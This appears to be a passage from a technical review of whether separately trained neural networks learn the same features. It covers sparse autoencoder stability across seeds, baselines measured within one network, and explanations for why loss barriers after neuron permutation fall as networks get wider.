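| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |

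The models and matching rules differ, so only the general trend is comparable. Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement increased with longer training and decreased when more latents were allowed to be active. SAEs with ReLU and an ℓ1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that frequent and clearly interpretable latents tend to be stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary.

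Part of the disagreement may arise because there is no single correct list of features. Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAE latents are not *canonical* units, the basic units that any good dictionary would find. Gerasimov and colleagues summarise the evidence as showing that latents vary with dictionary size and that latents from different dictionaries can be merged. A larger SAE may replace one latent with several more specific ones. Suppose A's dictionary has one latent for the names of months and B's has one for each of the twelve months. If all the months are equally common and make up a small part of the text, each of B's latents has a correlation of only 1/√12, or about 0.29, with A's. One-to-one matching would find no good match for A's latent, although the sum of B's twelve would match it perfectly.

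*Feature absorption* causes a different kind of mismatch. An SAE may have one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The specific latent can then stop the general one from responding to "lion". Suppose this removes 30% of the words that the general latent should detect in each of two dictionaries, with no overlap between the removed words. Of every 100 words that start with L, each general latent then responds to 70 and both respond to 40, so their correlation is about 0.57, even if both networks represent the first letter perfectly. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason for disagreement between seeds, because longer training increases absorption but also makes the dictionaries more similar.

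### Can more stable dictionaries solve the problem?

If the instability comes from the SAE rather than the network, a better dictionary might remove it. In 2025, Fel and colleagues proposed the *Archetypal SAE*, which restricts each decoder direction to a weighted average of a fixed set of points in the activation data. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The points are usually the centres of k-means clusters of the activations. Fel and colleagues reported that this restriction made dictionaries from different runs agree much better.

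Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, trace the improvement to the starting point. The runs used the same cluster centres as their initial decoder directions, so the two dictionaries were identical before training. Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same start and measured the distance between runs, defined as 1 minus the average cosine similarity of matched decoder directions:

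| Dictionary | DINOv2 (vision) | Pythia-160M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The ordinary SAE with a shared start was the most consistent in both models, so the restriction wasn't necessary for the agreement. In a further test on Pythia-160M, the archetypal dictionaries also had random starts. The distance between them fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while the distance between ordinary TopK SAEs fell to 0.17, so the restriction slowed convergence. The experiments covered one layer of Pythia and images from a single class (rabbits), so the restriction might still help elsewhere.

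They also found that if the mean activation is far from zero, all the cluster centres point in roughly the same direction, so unrelated dictionaries can look similar when compared by cosine similarity. In Pythia, the average cosine between two different centres was 0.362, and it dropped to 0.002 after they subtracted the mean activation.

Other approaches don't depend on a shared start. *Aligned Training* (2026), from the same two researchers, fixes the dot product between each latent's encoder and decoder vectors at 1. This made dictionaries from different seeds more similar in a test with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Gerasimov and colleagues pool the latents of many SAEs, remove duplicates and build a new dictionary from those that reappear most often. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tries to predict which latents will be stable from six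 statistics, so that researchers don't need to train many SAEs for each model.

A stable dictionary helps in comparing networks only if it still finds their features. A dictionary with a single latent along the direction of greatest variance would reappear in almost every run, but it would be of little use for finding what two networks share.

### The same-network baseline

Agreement between networks is only meaningful relative to the agreement between two dictionaries of one network. To see how to use this baseline, suppose that a dictionary finds each feature of its network with probability p, independently in every run. A latent then has a counterpart in a second dictionary of the same network with probability p. If network B has a fraction s of A's features, and B's dictionary is equally reliable, a latent from A has a counterpart there with probability sp. Dividing the two rates gives

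s = (match rate between networks) / (match rate within one network)

If 21% of latents match between networks and 42% match within one, the networks share about half of their features, not a fifth.

The same reasoning applies to correlations. If errors in the dictionaries act like independent noise, the measured correlation between the latents of networks A and B equals the true correlation times √(r_A r_B). Here r_A is the correlation between matching latents in two dictionaries of A, and r_B is the same for B. If the measured correlation is 0.6 and r_A and r_B are both 0.75, the corrected value is 0.6/0.75 = 0.8.

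Both formulas need a baseline from the same matching rule. Paulo and Belrose's 42% comes from comparing encoder and decoder vectors, so it is not a suitable baseline for the other studies in this section. Two latents can respond to mostly the same inputs even if their decoder cosine is below 0.7, so matching by activity could give a higher baseline. The dictionaries should also have the same size, sparsity and amount of training.

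Every dictionary should also have its own random start. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compared language models before and after deleting some of their weights. Between 50% and 80% of latents matched after light pruning, but only 1.1% to 3.9% matched between SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds. The paper treats the lower figures as a floor and reports that the pruned models are far above it. But a pruned model can't be more similar to the original than the original is to itself. The paper uses SAE seed 0 as its reference for comparisons between models, so the dictionaries probably matched because they had the same start. The SAEs in Gemma Scope, the public collection for Gemma 2, also all have the same seed, as Paulo and Belrose learned from its developers.

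Lan and colleagues did compare SAEs trained with different seeds on the same network. In Pythia-70m, SVCCA averaged 0.376 between corresponding layers, well below the 0.70 between the two Gemma models. But the SAEs for the seed comparison had much less training, so the gap doesn't show that the Gemma models agree with each other better than Pythia agrees with itself. In a one-layer model trained on children's stories, two SAE seeds scored 0.94, so a baseline measured on one model or SAE may not apply to another. Lan and colleagues also compared Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m using SAEs trained on the same 100 million tokens, which is closer to a fair comparison. SVCCA was moderately high at some layers, but RSA was very low.

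Neither Longon and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report this baseline, the match between two SAEs trained on the same network, for their pre-trained models. It would be especially useful for the intermediate layer of ResNet50, where SAEs lowered the matching score. If two SAEs trained on the *same* copy of ResNet50 also matched poorly, the dictionaries would explain the drop. If they matched well, the two copies would probably represent some different features.

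Even with the right baseline, the ratio mainly describes the stable latents. In the two-group model of Paulo and Belrose's results, if two networks shared only the features behind the stable 38% of latents, the match rate between them would be about 38%, compared with 42% within one network. The formula would then give a shared fraction of 0.90. But if every unstable latent stood for a real feature that an SAE finds only 7% of the time, each network would have about 290,000 such features and 12,000 stable ones, so the networks would share only 4% of their features.

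That calculation probably overstates the number of missing features, because many unstable latents come from the recurring subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found. Two networks could share these subspaces even if none of their unstable latents matched. One could test this by grouping the unstable latents in each network and checking whether the activity of groups in one network predicts that of groups in the other on new inputs. Two dictionaries of the same network would again be the baseline.

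## Network width and the barrier left after permutation

A wider layer has more neurons available for each feature. If neurons are hard to match because of superposition, wider networks should need dictionaries less, and reordering their neurons should remove more of the loss barrier. Barriers do fall with width, but less superposition is only one of three plausible reasons.

### Barriers at different widths

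Entezari and colleagues measured the effect of width before matching any neurons. In networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 32,768 neurons, the barrier rose with width, peaked at about the size at which the network could fit its training data, and then fell. Adding more layers of 1,024 neurons quickly raised the barrier. In VGG-16 and ResNet-18, width made no visible difference, and the barrier stayed near 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on CIFAR-100. Random guessing has the same error rates on these datasets, so the averaged networks probably couldn't get any worse, and a small benefit of width could have gone unnoticed.

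Width also affects the barrier left after weight matching in these kinds of network. Ainsworth and colleagues trained VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at increasing widths, and the barrier after matching fell to zero in the wider versions. Ito and colleagues, discussing this experiment in 2025, put the necessary width at 4 times normal for VGG-16 and 32 times normal for ResNet-20. A network 32 times as wide has roughly a thousand times as many weights. Sharma and colleagues found that barriers among three networks also fall as width increases, which they present as the first evidence that the strong reading of the conjecture may hold under some conditions.

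*Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhan, Li and Wu) studies networks with one hidden ReLU layer that learn from the outputs of a teacher network. As these networks get wider, the barrier left after permutation falls, rises to a peak and falls again, a pattern called double descent.

At very large widths, matching may not help. When Ito and colleagues averaged VGG-11 networks of 16 times the normal width, the barrier was 0.066 with the neurons left in place and 0.177 after weight matching. For fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST, it was 0.056 without matching and 0.155 with it. Matching did slightly better only on MNIST, where the barrier was 0.013 without it and −0.003 with it. The results varied widely between mergers, but they show that a barrier can fall with width for reasons other than better matching.

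One reason is that ReLU adds little distortion when two unrelated networks share the same neurons. Ito and colleagues calculate that for two long, unrelated random vectors u and v, ReLU(u + v) points in nearly the same direction as ReLU(u) + ReLU(v), with a cosine of about 0.93. Any study of width should therefore also measure the barrier with randomly paired neurons. It should also correct for the variance lost in averaging, as Jordan and colleagues did, because otherwise a difference in scale may look like a difference in features.

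### Closer partners among more neurons

The simplest explanation for the effect of width involves only sampling. Ferbach, Goujaud and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport*, treat each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its incoming weights. If both networks draw their neurons independently from the same distribution, larger samples contain closer partners. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one set of points onto another at the lowest cost, shows how quickly the distance shrinks. For m neurons with n incoming weights each (and n of at least 5), the typical distance between partners is proportional to

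m^(−1/n)

Halving the distance therefore takes 2ⁿ times as many neurons. This factor is 1,024 for n = 10, and about 10²³⁶ for neurons that read all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.

Their theorem for trained networks covers a single hidden layer and makes several assumptions:

- The network's output is the average of its neurons' contributions.
- Both runs draw their initial weights independently from the same bounded distribution.
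- Both runs train for the same length of time, using SGD with sufficiently small steps.
- The activation function is bounded and has a limited slope, like a sigmoid. ReLU is not bounded, though the paper mentions a weaker condition that could replace this one.
- The data are bounded, and certain averages over them change smoothly with the weights.

Under these conditions, for any error tolerance and any probability of failure, there is a width beyond which some permutation brings the averaged network's output within the tolerance of the average of the two networks' outputs. The same permutation works at every point on the line between the two networks and for almost every input. The proof relies on each neuron in such a wide network having little influence on the others. The neurons therefore evolve almost independently during training and still resemble independent draws at the end.

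For deeper networks, Ferbach and colleagues have to assume this independence. They prove their result for random Gaussian weights, where the width required in layer ℓ is about

m_ℓ ≈ (T_ℓ / ε)^(m_(ℓ−1))

Here ε is the error tolerance, T_ℓ is a constant that depends on the depth, and m₀ is the number of inputs. The width of one layer is the exponent for the next, because every neuron in a layer provides an incoming weight for each neuron in the layer above. Ignoring constants, a network with five inputs and a tolerance of 1/2 needs 2⁵ = 32 neurons in its first hidden layer and 2³², or about 4.3 billion, in its second. A better permutation wouldn't help much, since they also prove a lower bound with the same exponent. With one hidden layer, their result still requires far less width than the theorem by Entezari and colleagues. For ten inputs and a tolerance of 0.1, the required width falls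 from the order of 10²⁴ to 10¹⁰.

Real networks connect at far smaller widths. If sampling explains this, the weights of trained neurons must lie close to a space with far fewer than n dimensions. Ferbach and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for this case, in which the number of important dimensions, k, replaces the previous layer's width in the exponent. The faster rate holds only up to a certain width, beyond which the neglected dimensions start to matter.

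They also tested whether dimension matters in practice by training fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons on MNIST, at learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1. They estimated the dimension with the participation ratio described earlier. Higher dimensions generally went with larger barriers, although the relation was less clear at the highest learning rate. Width was constant, so it can't explain the differences in barriers. But the learning rate affects many properties of a network besides the dimension of its weights.

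Neurons in two networks can match closely even when each neuron mixes several features. Suppose a layer has eight neurons, and their weights on the cat and car features point in evenly spaced directions, at 22.5 degrees, 67.5 degrees and so on around the circle, so that every neuron mixes the two features. If a second network has the same layer rotated by 45 degrees, each of its neurons has exactly the same weights as some neuron in the first, so a permutation matches the layers perfectly. For any other rotation, some permutation pairs each neuron with one whose weights point at most 22.5 degrees away, so the paired neurons' inputs correlate at 0.92 or more. When the layer had only two neurons, the same 45-degree rotation lowered the correlation to 0.71.

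In a wide layer, a permutation can therefore have the same effect as a rotation. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that the layers of separately trained networks are related by linear maps that need not be permutations, and say that in the limit of infinite width some of the maps that work are also permutations. A very wide network could then have a near-zero barrier even if every neuron were a mixture.

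The sampling explanation can be tested without measuring a barrier. If neurons are independent draws, a neuron's nearest neighbour in its own network should be about as close as its partner in the other network. The near duplicates that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 fit this prediction, although their study looked mainly at the small share of universal neurons.

### Purer neurons

Superposition offers a different explanation, in which the barrier depends on the number of features per neuron. A layer with at least as many neurons as features could give each feature its own neuron, and a permutation would then be enough to match the networks. Once every feature has its own neuron, further widening should help little.

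Width may reduce superposition less than this suggests, because a wider network can also use its extra neurons to represent rare features that a narrower one leaves out. If the number of features grew as fast as the number of neurons, the neurons would be no purer.

In the toy networks of Longon and colleagues, neurons still matched poorly when there were half as many neurons as features. None of the networks was wider than that, so the results don't cover networks with a neuron for every feature. The researchers didn't average any weights, so we don't know how large the loss barriers were.

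### A few strong directions

The remaining explanation follows from the singular-direction analysis described earlier. According to Ito and colleagues, the rank of the weight matrices shrinks relative to network width as networks get wider. If 50 directions carry most of the activity in a layer, a permutation of 1,600 neurons can align them much more closely than a permutation of 100 neurons can. The averaged network then works well even if the rest of the weights don't match.

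The strong-directions explanation is closely related to the sampling explanation. Aligning k strong directions means matching neurons by k coordinates each, so the distance between partners should shrink roughly as m^(−1/k). But the sampling explanation predicts that partners are close in the other coordinates too, in which case matching should bring the full sets of weights close together. In the 2024 experiments by Ito and colleagues, weight matching removed only about 7% of the distance between wide VGG-11 or ResNet-20 networks. The matched neurons can therefore have been close in only a small part of their weights, which favours the strong-directions explanation.

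A result from Ferbach and colleagues also suggests this. They modified weight matching so that differences between two neurons' weights count more along directions where the incoming activity is large. This consistently worked better than ordinary weight matching for networks trained with SGD.

Weight decay can also change the rank without changing the width. Ito and colleagues attribute the barriers they found under weak weight decay to the higher rank of the weight matrices. But weaker weight decay penalizes a network less for storing weak features, so superposition could have changed too. They also measured these barriers between unmatched networks, where low rank helps by reducing interference between the networks. Low rank may not have the same effect after matching.

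### Matching several neurons to one

One-to-one matching works badly when one network has six neurons for faces and the other has five, as in the earlier example. If differences between seeds come mainly from sampling, such mismatches should matter less in wide layers. A group of near-duplicate neurons with an expected size of 4 typically varies by about 2 between seeds, or 50%, while one with an expected size of 400 varies by about 20, or 5%. Methods that can match several neurons to one should therefore help most in narrow networks.

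With ReLU, a neuron can be split without changing the network's function. For any α between 0 and 1,

ReLU(αz) + ReLU((1 − α)z) = ReLU(z)

So a neuron with input z can become two neurons with inputs αz and (1 − α)z and the same outgoing weights. Splitting one of the five face neurons gives six, which can then match the six in the other network. Theus and colleagues call such transformations *semi-permutations*. Attention heads can be split in a similar way, but GELU neurons can't. The soft permutations discussed earlier also let several neurons match one, but they change the network's function.

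If an averaged network improves with such a method, near duplicates are one possible reason, but superposition is another. In the shifted-pairs example, network A has neurons for features (1, 2) and (3, 4), and network B has a neuron for (2, 3). B's neuron correlates at 0.5 with each of A's two neurons. The sum of those two neurons contains all four features equally, and its correlation with B's neuron is

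(1/2 + 1/2) / √2 = 0.71

The match improves although A has no duplicate neurons and the sum is even less pure than its parts.

Researchers could distinguish these cases by merging neurons only within each network, which the method ZipIt also allows, and measuring each network's loss before averaging the networks. Merging near duplicates should barely increase the loss. Merging the neurons for (1, 2) and (3, 4) would increase it more, because the merged neuron would no longer indicate to later layers which pair contained the active feature.

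### A test with known features

Comparing networks of different widths can't separate the three explanations, because widening a network changes several things at once. It adds more neurons to choose from, reduces the number of neurons that must share features, and lowers the ratio of strong directions to width. Each of these can raise the correlation between matched neurons, which reduces the variance lost in averaging. Averaging two neurons keeps 75% of their variance at a correlation of 0.5 and 95% at 0.9. If the same share were lost again in each of 20 layers, 0.3% of the variance would remain at a correlation of 0.5 and 36% at 0.9. The barrier would be very different in the two cases, whichever change had raised the correlation.

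A better test would use toy networks with known features, like those of Longon and colleagues. One set of experiments would fix the width at, say, 64 neurons and vary the number of features (from 16 to 512) and how often each is active (from 50% to 1% of the time). A second set would fix the number of features at 64 and vary the width from 16 to 4,096 neurons. Each experiment would train networks from several seeds, match their neurons, and measure the barrier with both matched and randomly paired neurons.

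The same networks would also provide a measure for each explanation:

- **Sampling:** the distance from each neuron to its partner, compared with the distance to its nearest neighbour in its own network.
- **Superposition:** the share of a neuron's squared weights that belongs to its strongest feature. This is 1 for a pure neuron and 1/n for an equal mixture of n features.
- **Strong directions:** the participation ratio of the layer's activations, relative to its width.

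Because the features are known, one could also calculate the loss for each feature separately. The explanations make different predictions:

| Result | Closer partners | Purer neurons | A few strong directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barrier when there are more neurons than features | Keeps falling | Levels off once neurons are pure | Keeps falling |
| Barrier when features become rarer at the same width | Rises if the weights spread over more dimensions | Rises if neurons mix more features | Rises if activity spreads over more directions |
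| Features that the averaged network loses | No particular kind | Those that share neurons | Weak ones |

Making features rarer may change several of these measures together. The most useful comparisons would therefore be between settings that differ in how many directions activity is spread over but not in how pure the neurons are, or the reverse. One way to create such settings would be to make a few features much stronger.

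Existing studies cover parts of this test. Zhan and colleagues varied the width of networks that learn from a teacher, and Longon and colleagues measured superposition at three widths. Measuring loss barriers in Longon and colleagues' experiment would take little compute, since it only requires reordering and averaging the weights of small networks that are already trained. The experiment would also need at least one more width, above 64 neurons, to show whether the barrier levels off when every feature can have its own neuron.
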